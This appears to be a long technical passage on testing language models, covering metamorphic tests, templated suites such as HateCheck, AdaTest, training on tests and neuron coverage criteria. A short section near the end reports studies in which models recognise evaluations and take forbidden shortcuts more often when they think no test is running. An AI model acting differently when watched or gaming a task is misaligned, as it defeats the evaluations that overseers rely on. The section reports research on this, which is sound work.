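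Swapping locations can go wrong too. "It's like Siberia in this cabin" is a complaint about the cold, but "It's like Hawaii in this cabin" could be a compliment. A typo can also produce another word. Swapping two neighbouring letters in "How do I start a diary?" can give "How do I start a dairy?", which no longer duplicates a question about keeping a journal. In each case, the tester should ask how a careful reader would answer after the edit. If the reader's answer would change too, the test was wrong to expect the model's answer to stay the same.

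Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, measured how much bad edits can inflate a failure rate. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on SST-2 and deleted the word in each sentence that mattered most to its prediction. The prediction changed in 17.57% of cases. They then applied a filter that accepted an edit only if a second model judged that the old and new sentences implied each other and the new one was not much less fluent. Only 1.71% of the edits both passed the filter and changed the prediction. A drop is to be expected, because deleting "superb" from a review that contains no other verdict changes the review's meaning.

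The meaning filter also made mistakes. Chen and Besenk asked people to check a sample of edits from all their tasks and methods. People agreed that 179 of the 189 edits that passed the filter (94.7%) had kept their label, but they also agreed that 66 of the 108 rejected edits had. DistilBERT's true failure rate therefore probably lies between the rates measured with and without the filter.

### Half a million tests on three models

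Cho and colleagues built LLMORPH for a large experiment, which they published in 2025 as *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language systems, and collected 191 relations covering 24 tasks. The most common expectation was that the output should stay the same.

They implemented 36 of the relations and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two people or things in a text are related. For each task they drew 1,000 inputs from a standard dataset. The models, all now several generations old, were GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, a fine-tuned version of the open model Mixtral.

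They ran 561,267 test groups, each containing a source input and its follow-up. (The paper's conclusion gives 561,297, and its tables of results add up to 549,548.) On average, 18% of the groups violated their relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. It varied more between tasks, from 12% for question answering to 32% for naming relations, and most between the 36 relations, from 0% to 80%.

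| Change to the input | Expected output | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Different capitalisation | Same | 10% |
| Extra spaces | Same | 12% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Misspelled word | Same | 20% |
| Added negation | Different | 27% |
| Two entities swapped, as in parent and child | Opposite relation | 80% |

These rates include false alarms. To estimate how many, Cho and colleagues picked three violations at random from each combination of model, task and relation. This gave 967 to check by hand, although the paper's introduction gives the number as 937. Three of the researchers divided up the sample, looked at the inputs and outputs, and marked each violation as a real fault or one of several kinds of false alarm. They judged 62% to be real.

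Bad edits were the most common cause of false alarms. One edit changed a question about the capital of Chile into one about its "apitpul". Other false alarms came from comparing answers. For instance, a model asked how Charles I was related to Charles II could correctly answer either "son" or "successor", but the program would count a switch between them as a violation. In only one case, the relation being tested made no sense for the input.

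The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task, so the average of 38% is a poor guide to any particular test. The average also gives rare kinds of violation as much weight as common ones, because the sample took three from each combination. Multiplying 18% by 0.62 gives a rough estimate that 11% of the test groups exposed real faults. Earlier studies of metamorphic testing on language systems reported false-alarm rates from 0% to 57%.

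The datasets came with labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the answer to each source input was right.

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

Metamorphic testing missed most of the errors. The source answer was wrong in about 37% of groups, and in nearly three quarters of those the model's answers still satisfied the metamorphic relation. Some of the answers counted as wrong were probably valid but differed from the dataset's single label, especially in the task of naming relations. But testing also missed most errors in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which has only three possible answers. There, 29% of source answers were wrong, and the model's answers violated the metamorphic relation in only about a fifth of those groups.

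The 11% of groups in the bottom left corner are the main argument for using metamorphic tests even when labels exist. The model answered the original question correctly in these groups, so a test with labelled data would have found nothing wrong. Some of these groups are false alarms, but in the rest the model failed on the edited version.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violating groups nine times. Over the ten runs, 62% of the groups violated their relation more than half the time, and 28% did so every time. Only 8% never violated it again, so chance alone explains few of the violations.

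However, repetition did not separate real faults from false alarms. Among the violations checked by hand, 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms that came from bad edits. This makes sense because a garbled word like "apitpul" is equally hard to read in every run. A violation that recurs is unlikely to be random, but the expectation behind it may still be wrong.

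### Comparing answers in free text

A program can tell at once whether two labels match. For free text, it needs some way to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. LLMORPH uses a sentence-embedding model, which turns each answer into a vector so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. For vectors u and v, the program computes their cosine similarity:

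cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

By default, two answers count as the same if their similarity score is 0.8 or above and as different if it is 0.4 or below. A pair that scores 0.6 would therefore violate both a relation that expects the same answer and one that expects a different answer. Cho and colleagues chose these cut-offs by checking preliminary results by hand and keeping 75% of the real faults, knowingly giving up the rest to reduce false alarms. Terragni acknowledges that the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle".

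The similarity score raises false alarms and can also miss contradictions. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because "unknown" and a similar reply were scored as different in meaning. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may receive a high similarity score because they share a topic and most of their words.

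A check for entailment in both directions handles that case better. It uses a model trained on pairs of sentences to test whether each answer implies the other. Neither chest pain sentence implies the other, so they do not match. "She is a surgeon" and "She is a doctor" do not match either, because only the first implies the second. Whether that should count as a failure depends on the question.

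Testers can also use a large language model as a judge. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared such a judge with human raters on answers to legal questions, and they agreed 88.3% of the time. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, often because the answer was correct but lacked detail. In the other 0.9%, it accepted an answer that people rejected. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), model judges scored how well the answers in sets of five agreed in meaning. Their scores matched those of human experts for 66% of the sets and were within one point for 91%.

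A judge with a 10% error rate would be adequate for ranking models that differ widely, but in a metamorphic test with a violation rate of 10% or 20%, its mistakes could account for much of the result. Testers who rely on a judge should check a sample of its decisions on their own task.

### Separating a change of wording from chance

*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites evidence that large language models can give different answers to identical requests, even with settings that should make the answers repeatable. A metamorphic test normally runs the original and edited text once each, so it can mistake this variation for an effect of the edit. Suppose a model labels a text positive in 80% of runs, and an edit doesn't change that rate. A single run of each version will still produce different labels 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). To see whether the edit matters, the tester has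 to run both versions repeatedly and check whether answers differ more between versions than within one.

*FormInv* (2026) included this kind of baseline when it tested nine models on reworded mathematical theorems. Temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero or its equivalent. Results on the identical prompt hardly varied, so noise alone did not explain the differences between wordings.

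Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, used far more repetition. They asked each model 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times as written and 30 times in each of five rewordings, which produced 5,400 answers in total. The average similarity between answers was 0.93 to 0.97, both for repeats of the same question and across rewordings.

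These similarity scores are less reassuring than they sound. Dalla Pria and colleagues rescaled cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.93 corresponds to an ordinary cosine of 0.86. To compare rewordings of a question, they averaged the vectors of the 30 answers to each rewording, which smooths out random differences and may explain why GPT-5 scored higher across rewordings than on repeats of an identical question. A high score also doesn't show that the answers agreed on the main point, such as whether the virus can pass to an infant through breast milk.

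### What happens when questions are reworded

Rewording questions can change many individual answers while leaving overall accuracy almost the same. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with free-text answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy on one factual benchmark fell by 2.3 points when they replaced its original answer with its most common result across all wordings. Yet that result differed from the original for 21.8% of the questions.

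Faghih and colleagues checked their rewordings with a language model and a two-way entailment test, and human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample asked exactly the same thing. But if even 5% of rewordings were faulty, about 23% of questions with five rewordings would have at least one faulty one. Stricter checks did not change the study's conclusions, so bad rewordings are unlikely to explain most of the effect.

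de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested seven models as "reasoning agents", although the task was simply to solve 19 written science and mathematics problems step by step. They presented each problem in eight versions, including the original, a paraphrase, a reordering of the facts and a business setting. They scored each solution by its similarity to a reference solution and called a result stable if the score moved by less than 0.05. Stability ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

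De Zarzà and colleagues concluded that larger models are more fragile, but their stability figures do not show this consistently. The smaller Qwen3 model was steadier than the larger one (79.6% against 69.7%), but the larger model was steadier in the Hermes (67.1% against 50.7%) and gpt-oss (64.5% against 27.0%) families. They ran each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the instability may be due to chance. They also admit that one of the eight versions, which added a contrasting scenario, does not strictly preserve the meaning. That version lowered every model's average score.

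The clinical study by Alkaeed and colleagues has much stronger controls. They started with 200 multiple-choice medical questions and had GPT-4o-mini write ten rewordings of each, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. At least two of three entailment models had to judge that the original and the rewording entailed each other. Language-model judges and a clinician then reviewed those that passed, and 1,761 of the 2,000 remained. To remove random variation, the researchers read each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the options A to E.

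The study covered 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model and dataset, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed the answer. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. Some of this instability came from compressing the models to save memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, 20.2% of questions on one dataset were affected with compression and 12.1% without.

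On the harder dataset, MedQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the fewest such changes, at 15% of questions, but its accuracy was only 29%, where guessing among five options would give about 20%. The most accurate model, Qwen3-8B-Biomedical, answered 72% of the original questions correctly but had the most changes, at 37%. A model that is usually wrong has few right answers to lose, and the measure ignores switches between wrong answers, so choosing between these two models on this measure alone would mean picking the much less accurate one.

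## Repeated and missing cases in templated test suites

A small change of wording can alter a model's answer, so testers need many versions of each question, which templates produce with little effort. But even in a suite with thousands of cases, many may be near copies of each other, which makes the failure rate look more precise than it is. The suite may also have no cases for some behaviours because nobody thought of them. Adding more words to an existing template barely reduces the repetition and does not cover the missing behaviours.

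### What 2,000 cases are worth

A model that fails on "I didn't love the food" will probably fail on "I didn't love the flight" too, so the second result adds little to the first. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each household, since relatives tend to give similar answers. They correct for it with a number called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

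For a templated suite, m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same template. If ρ is 0, cases from one template agree no more often than cases from different templates. If ρ is 1, the cases from a template either all pass or all fail. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would measure the failure rate equally well.

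Suppose a suite has ten templates with 200 cases each, the correlation ρ is 0.5, and the model fails 30% of cases overall. A case then has a 65% chance of failing if another case from its template has failed, and a 15% chance if the other has passed. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, so the 2,000 cases provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would give a margin of error of 2 percentage points on the failure rate, when the real margin is about 20 points.

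The same formula shows what the tester gains by writing more cases or more templates, keeping ρ at 0.5.

| Templates | Cases per template | Total cases | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 17 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 67 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 190 |

With ten templates, the effective sample size cannot exceed 10 / 0.5 = 20, however long the word lists are. Forty templates with five cases each give a larger effective sample than ten templates with 2,000. This may partly explain why participants in CheckList's user study found so few extra bugs with templates.

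The correlation varies between templates. It is high when a model fails because of something that every case shares, such as a "not" at the end of the sentence, and low when failures depend on the word in the slot. Testers can estimate it from their own results. The calculation also assumes that testers want to draw conclusions about other sentences of the same kind. If they only care about the 2,000 sentences in the suite, they have tested all of them and the failure rate is exact.

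Testers can reduce repetition by writing more templates or removing cases that look redundant. Sekhon and colleagues use a model's internal activity to choose which cases to remove. Other researchers measure a suite's variety from its wording or from the concepts it activates inside a model.

### When near copies are useful

Near-identical cases are useful when the tester wants to compare them. CheckList's questions about doctors and secretaries revealed a gender bias because only the names and jobs changed. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a test suite for hate speech detectors, used this approach on a larger scale by filling the same templates with the names of seven groups, which gave 421 cases per group. A version of BERT fine-tuned on about 25,000 tweets classified 34.9% of the cases about women correctly, but between 69.1% and 73.9% of those about each of the other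 six groups. The sentences were otherwise the same, so the group's name must account for the gap. A second version, fine-tuned on different tweets, did worst on the cases about disabled people, classifying 37.1% of them correctly.

Repetition can also show which word causes a failure. One HateCheck test contains slurs that members of a group use about themselves in a friendly way, and a detector should not flag these uses. The first BERT model got 39.5% of these cases right. Its accuracy was 100% for one slur, 89.5% for another and 0% for the remaining three. With only one or two cases per slur, Röttger and colleagues could not have distinguished this pattern from chance.

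### What a pass leaves open

A model that fails a valid test has a fault, but a pass shows only that the model handles the sentences tested. Ribeiro and colleagues gave this warning about their own fairness tests, which the commercial sentiment services had passed.

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022) reports failures in the commercial services that CheckList tests on sensitive topics had missed. Ribeiro and Lundberg started from those tests and asked a language model to suggest similar ones. In the first round, Microsoft's service labelled "I am a racial minority" negative. Further rounds found many failures in groups of sentences about disability, homelessness and surviving illness, such as "I am a cancer survivor". All of these sentences are about as simple as those in the original template.

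Even a change of tense can expose a fault. In the same study, Microsoft's service correctly labelled "I really liked this place" positive but called "I really like this place" neutral. The service had failed only 4% of a CheckList test that included clearly positive sentences.

A model can score well on a capability even when the test suite leaves important parts of it untested. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) points out that CheckList's sentiment suite checks whether changing a person's name affects the result, but has no such test for organisation names. A high pass rate for named entities therefore does not show how the model would treat a review that mentions a company.

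Whole capabilities can be missing too. In CheckList's user study, the participants who worked without guidance tested only spelling and other robustness problems, vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, and occasionally who does what to whom, and none of them tested negation. CheckList's list of capabilities filled that gap for the other participants, but the list is also incomplete. When Microsoft's sentiment team tried CheckList, the team proposed testing whether the model handles paragraphs as well as sentences, which none of the ten suggested capabilities covers.

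### Asking people who deal with the problem

To find missing behaviours for HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-profit organisations that work on online hate. Most of these organisations monitor and report hateful posts. Few interviewees had a technical background, but most had experienced online hate themselves. Several were concerned that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful remark to condemn it. From the interviews and earlier research, Röttger and colleagues listed 59 behaviours to test.

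HateCheck kept 29 behaviours to test and dropped those that depend on context outside a single English text or for which people disagree about the right answer. It excluded humour because whether a joke is hateful depends on a value judgement. These exclusions made the labels reliable but left out some of the hardest cases that real moderators have to decide.

Eighteen of the tests contain hateful text, and the other 11 contain harmless text that resembles it. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". A detector that flagged every mention of a group would do well on the hateful tests but badly on the harmless ones.

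The suite also has far less repetition than one with ten templates of 200 cases each. Röttger and colleagues generated 3,495 cases from 460 templates, fewer than eight per template, and wrote another 406 by hand. If ρ were 0.5 here too, the templated cases would give about as much information as 800 independent ones. Five annotators then checked each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the case and all others from its template, which left 3,728 cases.

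The table gives the percentage of cases each system classified correctly. Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective and SiftNinja, two commercial moderation tools, in December 2020 and January 2021.

| Test | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Hate that uses a slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
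| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All 29 tests | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

The interviewees' concern was justified. Perspective had the best overall score and caught every direct threat, but it wrongly flagged 84.4% of the cases in which someone quoted hate to condemn it. SiftNinja did much better on those cases and on negated hate, but only because it labelled nearly everything harmless, including all but 9.0% of the hateful cases. SiftNinja would have ranked first on a suite of only harmless text.

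Interviews help a suite cover more cases, but the cases they add depend on whom the researchers ask and in which language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended HateCheck to ten languages and had to drop the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that can also be slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. Slurs and idioms that exist in only one of the new languages would need their own tests.

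### Letting a language model propose tests

Ribeiro and Lundberg's AdaTest uses a language model to search for failures that the tester would not have thought of. The tester starts with a few tests on a topic. AdaTest puts some of them, seven by default, into a prompt for GPT-3, which writes more in the same style, usually 25 to 150 at a time. AdaTest runs the new tests on the model under test and lists failures and near failures first. The tester reads the top few and keeps the valid ones, which go into the next prompt.

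Over several rounds, the suggestions move towards sentences that the model gets wrong. One participant started from "This is not good", which the sentiment model gave a probability of 0 of being positive. Later suggestions included "I didn't think the pizza was any good", with a probability of 0.28, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good", with 0.94.

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList in a study of ten people with experience in machine learning and NLP. Participants had eight minutes per task to find failures in Microsoft's sentiment service or in GPT-2, which they tested as an autocomplete tool. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, after the researchers removed invalid tests and near duplicates. Both tools had the same kind of interface, so interface design is unlikely to explain the difference.

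In a second study, 24 people with no technical background, half progressive and half conservative, looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective would label as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a tool that only showed the model's prediction as they typed. They always used the simpler tool first, so practice may have helped, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it could account for a factor of 2.5 at most.

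The participants also wrote statements on behalf of the other political side. Other raters from that side were only half as likely to accept these statements as something they might post. A tester who uses a language model to suggest many more sentences still needs to know what people in the affected group would say.

The strongest evidence that AdaTest fills gaps in test suites comes from a team that had already used CheckList. The team's model detected tasks in emails and meeting notes, and they had checked that changing a person's name did not affect the result. Two team members then used AdaTest for an hour and found many new bugs. For example, the model could treat "Karen will implement the feature" differently from "I will implement the feature". The earlier tests had missed this because they included names but no pronouns.

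AdaTest's results cannot show how often a model fails in normal use, because the program searches for failures. A hundred failures found in an hour might come from a weak model or from one rare fault that the program has explored thoroughly. To estimate the failure rate, the tester needs cases chosen without looking at the model's answers.

### How many of the proposed tests are valid?

Ribeiro and Lundberg note that tests written by language models are often invalid. For example, GPT-3 proposed "I'm tired of being silenced" as a sentence that should not count as negative. More recent models write better sentences, but native speakers still rejected about one in six of the cases generated for SEAHateCheck. Those cases came from machine-translated templates that people had already corrected, so the rejection rate may well be higher for tests that a model invents from scratch.

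An invalid test does more harm when the program sorts by failure, because a model that answers correctly will appear to fail it. Suppose a language model proposes 100 tests with two possible labels, and 20 of them have the wrong one. If the model being tested is right 70% of the time, it will fail 24 of the 80 valid tests and appear to fail 14 of the 20 invalid ones, so 37% of the apparent failures are mistakes in the tests. If it is right 95% of the time, it will fail only 4 valid tests but appear to fail 19 invalid ones, and the share rises to 83%. This share generally grows as models improve, so testers have to check the proposed tests more carefully.

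### Training on the tests

When a test reveals a fault, developers can try to repair it by training the model on similar cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth studied how far such repairs carry over to other behaviours. They trained BERT models on part of CheckList's suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension, then tested them on the rest. Splitting the cases at random is not enough to measure this, because near copies from the same template end up in both parts. So they also ran experiments where the training data left out a whole behaviour, a whole capability such as negation, or a whole type of test such as invariance tests.

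The table shows results for models trained on a mixture of test cases and ordinary data. The score is the harmonic mean of a model's average pass rate on the suite and its score on the usual benchmark, so a model has to do well on both to score highly.

| What the model had seen in training | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test cases | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
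| Other cases of the same behaviour | 94.2 | 94.0 | 91.4 |
| Other behaviours only | 91.0 | 77.9 | 66.5 |
| Other capabilities only | 80.1 | 72.6 | 64.4 |
| Other types of test only | 71.8 | 75.2 | 63.1 |

After training, the model handled nearly all new cases of familiar behaviours in all three tasks, but a developer who looked only at those cases would overestimate what it had learned. For reading comprehension, its score on behaviours it had not trained on was slightly lower than before training. Training carried over to untrained behaviours much better for sentiment. Part of that gain may have little to do with language skills, since the suite has neutral sentences and many tweets about airlines, which the benchmark lacks, and the model could have learned something about these from any of the tests.

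The results were worse when the second stage of training used test cases alone. On the ordinary benchmark, the reading-comprehension model's exactly correct answers fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. It had learned to pass CheckList's tests in a way that did not work on real passages. Mixing in ordinary data prevented this collapse, but none of the seven techniques that Luz de Araujo and Roth tried for improving generalisation was best on every task.

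Ribeiro and Lundberg observed the kind of shortcut that can cause such problems. They trained RoBERTa on duplicate pairs such as "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable". The model also came to treat pairs about becoming "more British" and "less American" as duplicates. After it was trained on templates for six behaviours, its accuracy fell from 44.4% to 32.9% on a harder set of question pairs, but by less than one percentage point on the standard validation data.

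Searching for new failures after each round of training and adding them to the data gave better results. Accuracy on the harder set rose to 53.8%, and the model rarely got worse at other behaviours in the CheckList suite. However, the developer has to keep writing new tests, because cases used in training can no longer show whether the repair worked.

Developers can also train on a suite without meaning to. Röttger and colleagues put every HateCheck case online, so the data used to train later language models may include them. This could explain some of the near-perfect scores models achieved on the suite in 2026. To rule this out, a tester would need new, unpublished cases.

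### Models that recognise a test

Some large language models can also tell when they are being tested, and may behave differently. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warned that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. A model can consider this and still behave as usual, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic has published little about how much the behaviour changes. One small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt telling the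 related model Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark, and the share of runs in which it took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work tentative, and it involved one task for an AI agent, which offers more opportunity to cheat than labelling a sentence does. But 200 sentences that differ by one word look nothing like ordinary use, so a model that can recognise tests should easily spot a templated suite.

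## Neuron coverage: definitions, properties and the move to transformers

A templated suite can contain hundreds of near copies, and one way to find them is to check whether they have different effects inside the model. If two sentences produce nearly the same activations, the second probably tests little that the first did not. Neuron coverage criteria turn this idea into a score. Most of them fit one general form:

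coverage(T) = |{u ∈ U : at least one test in T covers u}| / |U|

T is the test suite, U is the set of items the tests should cover, and the bars mean "the number of". In the cinema program, the items were statements, and a test covered a statement by running it. For a network, someone has to choose the items and decide what covering them means. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) sort the existing criteria by whether the items are single units, combinations of units within a layer, or combinations across layers.

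### Thresholds and bins

In neuron coverage (NC), the items are the network's units. A test x covers a unit n if the unit's activation φ(x, n) exceeds a threshold t:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : φ(x, n) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

N is the set of all units. (The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper requires *every* test to exceed the threshold, but in the experiments one test is enough.)

The score depends heavily on t, which Pei and colleagues set to 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments. When the range of outputs differed widely between layers, they rescaled each layer's activations for each input so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. This allows one threshold to be used for the whole network, but it also means that every input activates at least one unit in every rescaled layer, however weak the layer's original outputs were.

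With a threshold of 0.75, ten random inputs covered 33.1% of the units in one small network that reads handwritten digits and 0.3% of those in a large image classifier. A full test set of 10,000 digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the units in three digit networks, while the full test set for detecting malicious PDF files covered 100%. A score of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for that network.

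Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with bins. They ran the training data through the network and recorded the lowest and highest activation of each unit, then cut the range between them into k equal bins. In k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), every bin of every unit is an item:

KMNC(T, k) = Σₙ (number of unit n's bins that T reaches) / (k × |N|)

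With k bins per unit, one test covers at most one bin for each unit, or 1/k of the total. A suite therefore needs at least k tests to reach 100%, and with 1,000 bins per unit, 100 tests can cover at most 10%.

The bins have equal widths but may receive very different numbers of inputs. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, plotted the outputs of one unit in ResNet50, an image classifier, over its whole training set and found they clustered around zero. For such a unit, most tests land in the same few bins, and the outermost bins may exist only because of one or two unusual training examples.

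### Three inputs, two verdicts

Suppose a network has four units whose activations ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and a tester runs three inputs.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For NC, the tester sets the threshold at 0.5. For KMNC, each unit has four bins, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which makes 16 bins in all.

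| Tests run | NC | KMNC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/4 | 4/16 |
| A and B | 2/4 | 5/16 |
| A, B and C | 3/4 | 8/16 |

Input A drives units 1 and 4 above the threshold. Input B activates the same two units, so NC does not change, but unit 2 rises from 0.2 to 0.3, which falls in a new bin. Input C activates unit 2 for the first time and reaches three new bins. A tester who kept only the inputs that raised coverage would drop B under NC but keep it under KMNC.

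However, KMNC gives only a weak reason to keep B. All four activations changed by 0.1 between A and B, and only unit 2 happened to cross a bin boundary. With three bins per unit, unit 4 would have crossed a boundary instead, and with two, B would have covered no new bins.

Ma and colleagues also proposed top-k neuron coverage, which counts a unit as covered if its activation is among the k highest in its layer on at least one test. If the four units form one layer and k is 1, A and B both cover unit 1, and C covers unit 2. This measure needs no threshold, but the tester still has to choose k.

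A variant counts the distinct combinations of top-ranked units, but Yuan and colleagues' results show that it can work badly when k is poorly chosen. With k set to 10, each of 10,000 test photographs produced a different combination in ResNet50. So did each of 100,000 pictures they made by adding noise to 100 photographs. If every input counts as new, the criterion cannot help a tester find redundant ones.

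*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a stricter criterion from ordinary software testing that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. The network version applies this idea to pairs of units in neighbouring layers. Two tests cover a pair if the earlier unit's output changes sign between them, no other unit in its layer changes sign, and the later unit's output also changes sign. Sun and colleagues proved that this criterion is more demanding than NC.

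### Activations outside the normal range

Ma and colleagues call the range of values a unit takes in training its "major function region" and everything outside that range the "corner-case region". KMNC doesn't count values in the corner-case region, so they added two criteria that do. Neuron boundary coverage counts a unit when a test gives it a value below its lowest training value or above its highest. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only values above the highest.

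A fourth input D, with activations of 1.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6, would cover unit 1 under strong-activation coverage and units 1 and 3 under boundary coverage. Inputs A, B and C would score zero on both.

These two criteria look like a way to find unusual inputs, but quite ordinary inputs can also raise them. Suppose N texts set the range, and the tester then runs n more texts of exactly the same kind. Among all N + n texts, each is equally likely to produce a given unit's highest activation. The chance that the highest value comes from the new texts is therefore:

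n / (n + N)

With 5,000 tests and a range based on 5,000 texts, about half of all units should exceed their upper limit by chance. Doubling the number of tests would raise that to two thirds. If the range were based on 364,000 texts, the size of the QQP training set, only 1.4% of units should exceed their limit with 5,000 tests.

Ren and colleagues ran 5,000 ordinary, correctly classified test texts through three transformers and measured strong-activation coverage of 45% to 50%. That is about what chance would produce if roughly 5,000 texts had set the ranges. So a high score on either criterion is hard to interpret without knowing how much data was used to set the ranges.

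### What a coverage score should do

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that any coverage criterion should have three properties that testers take for granted in ordinary software. The first is monotonicity, which means that adding tests never lowers the score f, so f(X) ≤ f(Y) for any test suites X ⊆ Y. The score should also not depend on the order in which the tests run, and it should have a known maximum, so that a tester can set a goal and decide when to stop.

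NC, KMNC and the boundary and top-k criteria have all three properties because each counts the items that at least one test has covered. An extra test can add items to this set but never remove them. The order of the tests does not affect the final set, and the count cannot exceed the total number of items.

Test order can still matter when a tester uses the score to choose between tests. Under NC, a tester who keeps only inputs that raise coverage will keep A and discard B if A runs first, and do the opposite if B runs first. NC for the whole suite is the same either way, but the tester ends up with different sentences.

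A known maximum may also be unreachable. No test in the example activates unit 3, and the tester has no simple way to tell whether any input could. Pei and colleagues found some units in the last layers of their image networks so hard to activate that they excluded those layers when timing how quickly their program could reach 100% coverage. Kim and colleagues point out that full coverage is often impractical for ordinary programs too, so developers settle for a reasonable level.

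The opposite problem is that coverage can reach its maximum too easily. On Ren and colleagues' 5,000 texts, BERT's neuron coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0.25, 99.9% at 0.5 and 83.0% at 0.75. Llama 2, a larger model, scored 96.6%, 60.3% and 37.1% at the same thresholds. At the 0.25 threshold, no further test could have raised BERT's score, even one very different from the first 5,000.

### NLC: measuring the spread of a whole layer

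Criteria that treat each unit separately do not measure how units vary together. Yuan and colleagues argue that the units of a layer process an input jointly, so a criterion should describe the spread of the layer's outputs as a whole. Their criterion, neural coverage (NLC), needs no threshold or bins.

NLC starts from the covariance of each pair of units i and j over the test suite:

ςᵢⱼ = average of (oᵢ − μᵢ)(oⱼ − μⱼ)

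Here oᵢ is unit i's output on a test and μᵢ is its average over the suite. The covariance is positive if the two units tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a unit with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its outputs spread. For a layer with m units, NLC averages the sizes of all m² values, ignoring their signs:

NLC of the layer = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |ςᵢⱼ|

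The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. If the four units in the earlier example form one layer, A alone scores 0 because one test has no spread. A and B together score 0.0025, and adding C raises the score to about 0.041. NLC separates B, the near copy, from C, the different input, much more sharply than KMNC, which counts one new bin for B and three for C.

Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion. For example, it should describe continuous outputs without cutting them into categories, account for correlations between units, need little computation to update and have no settings for the user to choose. They judge that NLC meets all eight and that none of the 12 older criteria they compared it with does. Kim and colleagues object that NLC lacks monotonicity, independence of order and a known maximum, which are not among the eight requirements.

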